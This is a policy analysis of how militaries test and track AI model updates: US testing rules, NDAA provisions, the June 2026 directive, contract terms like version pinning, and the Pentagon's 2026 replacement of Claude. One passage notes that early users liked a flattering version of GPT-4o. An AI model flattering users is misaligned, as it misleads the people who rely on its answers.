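A notice is probably enough when an update adds a simple instruction. Operators need practice when an update introduces errors in cases where they have learned to trust the software, or changes when a person has to take over from it. They are unlikely to learn the new errors quickly from daily work alone. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs about AI, cites research in which people who got little feedback about an AI's performance fell back on rules of thumb that led them to rely on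 it both too much and too little. Practice on old reports with known answers gives analysts immediate feedback, and their mistakes do no harm.

CSET recommends thorough training for all operators, formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and regular certification of units that use decision-support systems. Certifying units on a fixed schedule isn't enough, because a unit might pass in January with version 4 and receive version 5 in March. Units should also be certified again after any update that requires operators to practise. CSET's proposal for a "responsible AI officer" in each unit would give somebody the job of passing on new information and recording incidents.

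One way to check that analysts understand a change is to give each of them 20 translated reports, half of them with a wrong grade from the tool. This is better evidence than a signature or a click on "I have read this", which proves very little. The unit might require analysts to catch at least eight of the ten errors. But an analyst who catches 60% of errors on average would still have about a 17% chance of passing, so testers should give more reports to anyone with a borderline score. They should also count how many correct grades each analyst rejects, because someone who rejects every grade will catch every error.

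Analysts may do well in the exercise and then return to their old habits. Testers can check the system's records to see how many of the translations marked as routine an analyst opened in the first week and a month later. If many went unopened, the notice may be unclear or the unit may lack the time to follow it. It might then be safer to stop the tool from grading translations, so that analysts have to read them. That would be another update, and testers would need to check that the tool still recognises which reports are translations.

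## Rules, contracts and institutions that tracking depends on

Testers and operators will track performance reliably only if a rule makes it somebody's job, and they cannot do much of the work unless the supplier has agreed to help. The American rules are recent and uneven. For example, a detailed testing manual covers a vehicle detector that the Army buys through the normal acquisition system, but not the chatbots on GenAI.mil, which probably change more often.

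### The manual on operational testing

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, on operational testing of AI, took effect on 9 December 2024. Under the manual, each system's test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes to the design or the environment that may require more tests. It must also include a model card, a similar card for the data, and a list of measures that testers will repeat while the system is in service. Testers must enable "timely detection of data drift" and support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

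Suppose the Army tests a launcher detector in a desert and then sends it to Norway. The monitoring plan should treat snow as a change of environment, and the programme manager's criteria might require new tests if the detector finds fewer than 85% of the launchers in an audit. If it fails those tests, the unit could switch to a safer mode in which an analyst checks every image.

The manual requires testers to support rollback, but it doesn't require the programme manager to keep an old version in working order. It also doesn't set how often a system must be monitored. Test plans must relate changes in performance to earlier testing, which is almost a requirement to compare versions. But a programme could meet it by comparing two averages, which would hide negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

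Besides generative AI, the manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It concentrates on supervised learning, where developers train a model on examples with known answers, because its test procedures are the most mature. The department promised to update the manual later, but in July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still gave the original date and recorded no change.

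The delay has a technical reason. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging while the models keep changing. Waiting for better methods makes less sense for chatbots that more than a million people already use than it might for a weapon that nobody has fielded yet, since even a simple comparison of two versions would be better than none. The board that the January 2026 memorandum created could also waive the manual, though not a statute.

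### What Congress has ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which Congress sets military policy, and the one for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Four of its sections bear on tracking:

| Section | Who has the duty | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | The Secretary of Defense, with a team led by the Pentagon's AI chief | Create a common framework and assess every major AI system | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 |
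| 1512 | The Secretary of Defense | Write a security policy for AI and report on current practice | Policy by 16 June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 |
| 6602 | The head of each intelligence agency | Track and evaluate the performance of AI the agency buys or builds | None |
| 6603 | The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer its director names | Set standards for testing models in proportion to risk | None |

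The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) comes closest to a general system for assessing AI. It requires an assessment framework with performance standards, test procedures and documentation requirements. By 1 January 2027, the Secretary of Defense must name offices to lead on particular uses of AI. The department's AI chief must also issue department-wide guidance on commercial models. The section creates a team that closes at the end of 2030, when another office takes over its duties. The Institute for Law & AI lists the framework among the most important provisions for government oversight of AI.

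But the section orders only one assessment of each major system. If the Pentagon assessed GenAI.mil in December 2027 and Google replaced its Gemini model in January, the assessment would describe a version no longer in use. The framework must also include "time periods for validating artificial intelligence models", so the team could fix this by, for example, making every assessment expire when the model changes.

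The definition of a major system leaves another gap. A system counts only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it affects an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. A targeting tool with 200 users would therefore fall outside the definition, however dangerous its errors, while a personnel chatbot with 600 users might meet it.

The Secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step. As worded, finishing a step triggers this duty but missing a deadline does not, so the Pentagon would not have to brief Congress if the team never formed. The section also doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the briefings, so neither the passing of the June deadline nor a lack of public news about the team is evidence of whether it exists.

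The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a policy that includes standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. These standards are meant to protect systems against corruption and unauthorised manipulation, such as an attacker altering a model's weights. Checking the file's hash would detect that, but it would also pass an official update that made the model worse at translation, because the supplier was authorised to make the change. Policies written to meet this section may therefore produce useful records of versions without measuring how well those versions perform.

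Only the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) uses the word "track". It requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate AI's efficacy, safety, fairness and several other qualities. This covers part of the military because some intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), belong to the Pentagon. Lawfare counts the section among the act's safety provisions. But the section doesn't specify how or how often to track these qualities, or require agencies to report the results. An agency that reviewed its translation model once a year could claim to comply even if the supplier had replaced the model six times between reviews.

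The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* covers publicly available models that intelligence agencies run on classified networks. The intelligence community's existing AI policies must apply to these models as far as possible. New test standards must cover common uses, including machine translation and object detection, and agencies are to have a secure place to test models "prior to acquisition". That phrase could exclude updates, because an agency acquires nothing new when a supplier replaces a model under an existing contract. The section applies only to the intelligence community, so it doesn't cover an Army brigade using the same translation model.

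### The unfinished 2027 act

A draft of the 2027 act would deal with versions more directly. A May 2026 subcommittee print of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contained three relevant sections, though their wording and numbering may have changed since.

One section would write the 30-day target for new models into law for the Pentagon's shared AI platforms. It would also create a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status. The registry would be a large improvement if its performance entries included results from military tasks. However, the section's annual report to Congress would cover progress towards the 30-day target, and the performance records could stay inside the department.

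Another section would require a new policy for autonomous weapons and for AI that supports decisions about using force. The policy would have to include procedures for rapidly fielding systems after "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". The committee's summary calls this "rapid revalidation", which suggests some testing. The bill leaves the amount of testing to the department, though it requires testing in proportion to the risk and periodic review of systems already in use.

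The remaining section would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, including cases where an AI system materially degrades a mission's performance or reliability. If an update made a detector miss half the launchers it used to find, the unit would presumably have to report it. The unit would still need a baseline of the detector's earlier performance to know that the update had caused the misses.

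The House committee approved its bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk. The two chambers were still negotiating in November. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle the act at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. None of these sections can help a tester until the act is settled.

### The June 2026 directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security that replaced President Biden's 2024 directive. It contains the strongest American rule on unannounced updates. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can materially modify an AI system that people depend on for their missions without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump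 Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes this as prior approval.

Taken literally, the rule forbids the *capability* to make such changes, and a supplier that runs a model on its own computers has that capability whatever it has promised. Only a copy on government-controlled computers would fully satisfy this reading. However, the reference to contractual clauses suggests that a promise may be enough in practice. The directive also doesn't define a material modification. A supplier might in good faith treat a lower default reasoning effort as a minor change, although such a change made Claude Code noticeably worse in 2026.

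Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies, so one unannounced change would presumably not be enough. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, for instance for urgent operations or testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the directive's principles to become contract requirements. Suppliers would then learn what counts as material.

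The same directive pushes agencies to update quickly. It gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing processes so that they rapidly receive the newest models from several suppliers. By the same date, the Secretary, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for sustaining high-security systems after fielding. Two White House officials review the methods, which are to be published only "where appropriate", so testers outside the secure networks may never see them.

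The directive also defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from unintentional losses in performance. But the public text never uses the term again, so it doesn't order anyone to respond to such a loss. A classified annex, due in early September, may include such an order.

### Contract terms

Whatever the rules require, testers can't compare two hosted models if the contract lets the supplier switch one of them off. For the report-sorting tool, a useful contract might contain these terms:

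| Term | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The supplier describes each change 30 days ahead, or within a day for an urgent fix | Operators find out from bad outputs |
| Version pinning | The unit keeps version 4 until it asks for version 5 | Version 5 arrives before the tests are finished |
| Overlap | Both versions run for at least 90 days | The unit can't go back to version 4 |
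| Access for testers | Testers can run all 1,000 reports on both versions, and the supplier may not keep or train on them | The test set leaks |
| Logs | Every output carries a version identifier, and the military keeps a copy | Nobody can match an error to a version |
| Rights to test results | The military may share results with other units, allies and contractors | Each office has to discover the same fault |

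The notice clause should cover any change that can alter outputs, including changes to filters, default settings and servers. A clause limited to "the model" would not have covered Anthropic's three faults of August 2025. A supplier can't give notice of a fault it hasn't found, so the contract should also require it to report faults once it knows about them.

A pin needs to name one dated version. Suppliers often offer a general name that always points to the newest version, and a unit's software is not pinned if it uses that name. Even a dated name may cover only the model, so the contract should also fix the supplier's standing instructions and default settings.

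Testers also need to get involved before the military signs a contract. Under the manual on operational testing, they work with the programme manager on contract terms that would give them the developer's training data, model weights and training methods. The maker of a specialised detector may agree to this, but suppliers of closed language models seldom hand over their weights. Under Pentagon purchasing rules, commercial software normally comes with the licence that ordinary customers get, unless the two sides negotiate something else. The U.S. Congress has told the intelligence community's chief information officer to provide template contract terms on data rights and competition, but agencies only have to consider them.

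Rights to test results are easy to overlook. Some database suppliers' licences have long forbidden customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. If a military accepted a similar clause for a translation model, it might not be allowed to warn an ally that the new version translates "minefield" as "field".

### When a pinned version expires

Pinning delays an update but rarely prevents it. For example, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying ChatGPT users in 2025, but on 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Customers who connected their own software to GPT-4o could keep using it for the time being, so when a customer loses access to a model can depend on how they connect to it.

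Fifteen days would be too short for the graded procedure described earlier, which takes 30. Even 60 days, the minimum notice that Anthropic has promised before retiring a public model, can be too short if the new version fails. Suppose testers of the sorting tool begin on the day the notice arrives:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The supplier announces that version 4 will end in 60 days |
| 30 | Version 5 fails its tests on translated reports |
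| 45 | Engineers finish rewriting the instructions |
| 60 | Version 4 disappears |
| 75 | Testers finish testing version 5 with the new instructions |

For the last 15 days, the unit has to use a version that has failed its tests or sort the reports by hand. An overlap of 90 days would leave 15 days to spare. The unit should also begin testing when the new version comes out, rather than when the supplier announces the end of the old one.

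A unit that stays on a pinned version as long as possible tests less often, but it has to take more changes at once. If the supplier updates monthly and the unit updates once a year, the unit takes twelve updates together. That may bring many negative flips, and it will be harder to find out which change caused them.

If the military uses an open model, it can keep the weights and run them for as long as it has suitable hardware. But it then has to find and fix security problems itself, and the model may perform worse than the best closed models. For a narrow task such as sorting reports, an open model could still be the better choice.

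### Why suppliers resist

Keeping old versions running costs money. If a supplier updates monthly and keeps each version for 90 days after its replacement, it has to run four versions at once. Anthropic has said that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Old versions also occupy computers that could serve new ones, and the Pentagon complains of too little computing capacity.

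Suppliers also have security reasons for retiring old versions. An old version may be easier to manipulate, and engineers have to repair each version separately. Thirty days' notice of a security fix would leave customers exposed for a month and might tell attackers where the weakness is. The directive's approval rule could also leave customers exposed if officials took weeks to approve each fix. A contract can allow urgent fixes at once, provided the supplier reports them privately and testers check them afterwards.

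Disputes over trade secrets are harder to settle. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects to sections in both chambers' bills that would give the government "government purpose rights" by default in everything a contractor delivers. These rights would let the government use technical data and share it with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial purposes. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would need "clear and convincing evidence" that it was entitled to them.

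The Chamber argues that the Pentagon already has rights in publicly funded data and can buy more when it needs them. It warns against forcing companies to give up the rights that make investment worthwhile, and supports a mediation body and an ombudsman instead. The argument has some force, because a small company whose main asset is a detector might not sell to a military that could pass its design to a competitor. But buying rights later is a poor solution for AI, because by the time testers discover that they need an old version's records, the supplier may have deleted them or may be the only seller.

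The proposed rights would also help less with hosted models than with equipment, because they apply to what a contractor delivers, and a company that offers a model over a network may never deliver the model itself. According to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, the House committee's chairman doubted in November that major reforms to help the services repair their own equipment would survive the negotiations. Testers will probably have to keep negotiating for access one contract at a time.

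Suppliers have a strong case that keeping every version for years costs too much, but giving notice should add little cost because they already know what they plan to change. A military with limited bargaining power should therefore insist on notice and version identifiers first, and pay for longer overlaps between old and new versions only on the systems where an error would do the most harm.

### Whether enough people can do the testing

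In May 2025, Hegseth cut DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, from 94 staff to 46. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called them reckless and warned that the smaller office might struggle to oversee important programmes.

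The armed services' own test agencies run most operational tests, so the cuts to DOT&E didn't halve the number of people testing systems. DOT&E approves test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress. This arrangement gives some support to Hegseth's complaint about duplication. But the services want their own programmes to succeed, so an outside office is more likely to insist on an unwelcome test.

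The cuts matter especially for AI updates because DOT&E is responsible for Manual 5000.101. The office lost half its staff about six months after promising to update the manual, and it would have to write the test procedures for generative AI. It may still manage this with help from the Pentagon's AI office and the NSA. But DOT&E warned in 2023 that the services might field AI before testers were ready, and a smaller staff makes that more likely.

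New test facilities could help if they are funded. The White House ordered a plan for computing capacity that should include an AI test range, but only if Congress provides the money. The House Armed Services Committee's print would create a directory of American test sites and allow regional test centres. These would be useful for testing driverless trucks, but a team comparing two summarising tools mainly needs experienced analysts to decide the right answers, and a test range doesn't supply them.

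### British and NATO rules

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, a few weeks before the American manual. It covers AI throughout its life, including after fielding, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for its safe and ethical use. The American manual is more specific about test data and triggers for new tests, but the British approach makes it clearer whom to ask when a fielded system changes. The Pentagon's reluctance to say who runs Maven shows why that is useful. The two approaches would work best together, because a named officer still needs test results.

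In 2021, NATO's members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI. One is that they will test and assure AI applications for well-defined uses "across their entire life cycle". This includes updates, but it doesn't set pass marks or require members to tell one another when a version changes. Each country decides how to apply the principle.

Limits on sharing test results could cause trouble in shared headquarters. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025, so officers from many countries may depend on the same update. If American testers found that a new version missed more vehicles in snow, Norwegian officers would need to know before winter. A contract that let NATO's members share test results would help them more than a general principle of sharing.

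## The replacement of Claude in Pentagon systems in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon set out to stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model, and gave itself six months to move the work to other companies' models. Changing suppliers is riskier than most updates because prompts (the questions and instructions people give a model) that worked well with the old model may not work as well with the new one. The Pentagon also made this change while it was using Claude in a war with Iran.

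Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't restrict lawful use of a critical capability, and Anthropic replied that its exceptions covered broad areas of use rather than operational decisions. When talks failed, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

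### How the phase-out unfolded

Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Most of the early dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court opinion, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), which describes memos. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reported the May agreements.

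| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out, to end on 27 August |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, orders removal within 180 days, by 2 September |
| 2 April | A second memo from Davies moves the deadline to 29 September |
| 1 May | The Pentagon signs agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks |
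| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own removal order |
| 27 August | A California court rules for Anthropic in one of its two cases |
| 10 September | Emil Michael says about 90% of the classified work has moved |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon in the other case |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Contractors had less time than the official deadlines appeared to give them. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors on 9 July, though it had apparently told some of them earlier. They had until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products and 1 September to remove them. This left 31 days after the inventory to test and install a replacement. The graded procedure described earlier takes about that long, but only if the test material is ready beforehand.

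The inventory was difficult because software companies often build on one another's products, and a user may not know that an application depends on Claude. A unit that doesn't know this can't record a baseline before Claude is replaced, and may not understand why the application's answers are different afterwards.

### Whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude

Public accounts disagree about when Claude left Palantir's Maven platform. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and a spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. But several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department had still been using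 Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

Both accounts could be true. Palantir might have changed Maven's main model by the summer while some units kept their own Claude workflows. Michael also didn't say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or requests. A log of which model produced each output would settle the question. Investigators would need the same log if a mistaken strike occurred during the changeover.

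Davies could grant exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" for work that had no viable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the NSA was still allowed to use Anthropic's products.

On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and also ruled out supply-chain activities and the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than the October statement because it does not rule out other uses.

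### The forecasts and the outcome

Before the ban, an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Michael was more optimistic in March, saying in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* that workflows with the other models were "very similar" and that he expected minimal disruption. On the same day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a more cautious forecast in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Two people outside the department gave longer estimates in a Reuters report that Military Times published.

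| Who | Forecast in March | Outcome, as far as is public |
|---|---|---|
| Emil Michael | Replacement within six months, with minimal disruption | The Pentagon announced the end of use after just over seven months. No measure of disruption is public |
| Cameron Stanley | More than a month to start moving operations against Iran to another model | The classified-network agreements came about six weeks later |
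| An unnamed contractor | Months to recertify systems that run on Claude | Consistent with the time the phase-out took |
| Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an existing one | The whole phase-out took less time, but what certification the new systems received isn't public |

Michael was nearly right about the date. Saunders's estimate looks too long for the phase-out as a whole, though it may have been right for some systems. The Pentagon might have approved the new models provisionally or dropped some uses of Claude. Tucker reported that ChatGPT needed months of security testing even for unclassified work on GenAI.mil.

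Some of the disagreement arose because people were estimating different tasks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying it was "simple to swap out the models", which describes installation. Certification and rebuilding the software around the model take longer, and users then have to learn where the new model makes mistakes.

It is harder to judge whether the disruption was minimal. In March, one official told Reuters that people were searching some large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel instead of asking Claude. Another said developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some staff were delaying the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. These accounts come from a few unnamed people in the first weeks, when disruption was probably near its worst. Six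 months later, Michael said the transition had "been great", but he gave no figures either.

To measure the disruption, the Pentagon would have needed to record how long common tasks took and how many errors people found, before and after the change. It would also have had to separate the effects of the model from those of the software around it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the difference on missing features, such as access to email, so the comparison shows little about which model is better.

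### Maven's dependence on one model

Michael said in September that relying solely on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. His main concern was that the model might fall behind its rivals, but relying on one model also makes a forced replacement harder to test, because so much work has to move at once. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, so one change to Maven's model may affect work that several separate tools used to do.

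According to the BBC's sources, analysts used Maven to organise satellite images, drone footage and other data, then used Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and could not launch a weapon.

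Errors by the AI could still have serious consequences. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was using AI to process about 1,000 potential targets a day, with a human in the loop. If a change of model altered the result for just 1% of them, it would affect about ten targets a day.

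Two people told Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One of them said that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Some of this software probably needed little change, because ordinary code still runs without the tool that wrote it. Prompts are more of a problem because they may depend on how Claude orders a summary or expresses doubt.

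Michael said workflows were "very similar", but an analyst might follow the same steps on the same screen and get a summary that leaves out a warning. It isn't publicly known how many prompts Palantir rewrote, which parts of Maven it rebuilt, or how it tested them. Developers elsewhere in the department also expected to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Anyone rebuilding those agents would have needed examples of the old agents' output to check the new ones against.

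### The comparison by 25 heavy users

The Pentagon asked some operators to compare possible replacements for Claude. *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, relies on one unnamed senior defence official. According to the official, the tests began in early March with 25 "power users", who were already heavy users of the department's AI tools. They came from five theatre commands, the headquarters that run operations in different parts of the world. They tried models, including ones from OpenAI and Google, on a platform separate from Maven. The Pentagon wanted to know which models the users favoured and which best supported military operations.

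The official said that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that varying the prompts for each model helped it perform at its best. This resembles the earlier distinction between fixed and rewritten instructions, though the official didn't describe two formal stages. The official also declined to share measurements or rankings. The Pentagon was considering publishing the final evaluation but doesn't seem to have done so.

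Such a comparison can be useful because people who do the work can tell whether a summary contains what a commander needs. They may find that one model suits intelligence reports while another suits supply planning, and they can show how much rewriting a prompt needs. The official said some users had expected to prefer Anthropic's model but were less resistant to trying others than the Pentagon had feared.

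Users' preferences are weak evidence of how well a model works. Early users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. A contractor had told Reuters in March that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right about Grok, since a model can be fast and inconsistent. Michael didn't say which version of Claude he was comparing with the newer versions of ChatGPT, so the models' age may have influenced users as much as who made them.

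Twenty-five people are also too few to show which of two models is preferred when the preference is slight. If each user picked a favourite from two equally popular models, a split of 15 to 10 or wider would occur about 42% of the time. The split would have to be at least 18 to 7 before chance would produce one that wide less than 5% of the time. If each command supplied five users, all five in a given command would pick the same model by chance about 6% of the time. Comparing the commands would therefore provide little evidence about whether they need different models.

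Having each user grade more outputs would help, but only to a limited extent, because one person's grades tend to be correlated. If each of the 25 users graded 40 outputs, testers would have 1,000 grades. With a correlation of 0.1 between grades from the same person, these would be about as informative as 204 independent grades. Heavy users are also better than most people at getting good results from a model, so their experience may not predict how well it works for others. Because the tests took place outside Maven, testers couldn't check Maven's prompts and data connections.

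The official also didn't say whether Claude was one of the models tested. If it wasn't, the Pentagon could use the comparison to choose between OpenAI's and Google's models, but not to find out what either got wrong that Claude had got right.

The same 25 people could have produced much stronger evidence. For example, testers could have collected 600 old tasks for which analysts now knew what a good output should contain, and run them through Claude and two possible replacements. Each person would then have graded 72 of the 1,800 outputs without knowing which model wrote them. At five minutes each, the grading would take six hours per person. By the earlier formula, 600 tasks are nearly enough to detect a five-point change in accuracy when a fifth of the tasks flip. Preparing the tasks would take longer than grading the outputs, and a second round with rewritten prompts would double the grading.

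### How the replacement compares with the earlier steps

Much of what the Pentagon did may be secret, so "unknown" in this table doesn't mean that nobody did it.

| Step | Status | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| List every use of the old model | Documented for some contractors | The Air Force Research Laboratory ordered contractors to report their uses. How complete the reports were is unknown |
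| Record a baseline for Claude | Unknown | No scores or saved outputs |
| Compare old and new on the same items | Unknown | An unnamed official described giving several models the same prompts, but not whether Claude was included |
| Try the replacement with operators | Reported by an unnamed source | The 25-user comparison, without results |
| Release in stages | Gradual migration documented; staged tests unknown | Michael's 90% figure, but no sign that results at one stage decided the next |
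| Tell users what is different | Unknown | Orders to remove Claude, but no notice of how the new models behave |
| Keep a way back | Documented, but narrow | Exemptions from Davies, each of which required a plan for reducing the risk |

The missing baseline is the most serious gap because, if testers didn't save Claude's outputs, the ban makes it difficult to compare Claude with the new models.

The phase-out offered a good opportunity for that comparison. If other models reached classified networks soon after the May agreements, they could have overlapped with Claude for nearly five months, longer than the 90 days suggested earlier for a contract. Testers could have run both on the same secret reports. Until the new models were approved, testers could have prepared with unclassified reports written to resemble the secret ones.

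The ban prevented nearly everyone from going back to Claude, so if the new model had failed a test, users would have had to do the task by hand or use the new model with extra checks. Comparing the two models would still have been worthwhile because it could have shown which tasks needed those checks. Kahn warned that people would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones, and that users with the most customised workflows were most at risk. A notice listing the new model's typical errors on each task would have helped those users most.

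Changing suppliers doesn't remove the need to watch for updates, because OpenAI and Google also train and update their models. The appeals court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version after deployment.

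The replacement may not be permanent. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). If the Pentagon brought Claude back, it would probably receive a newer version than the one it removed. Testers would then need a baseline for the models now in use.
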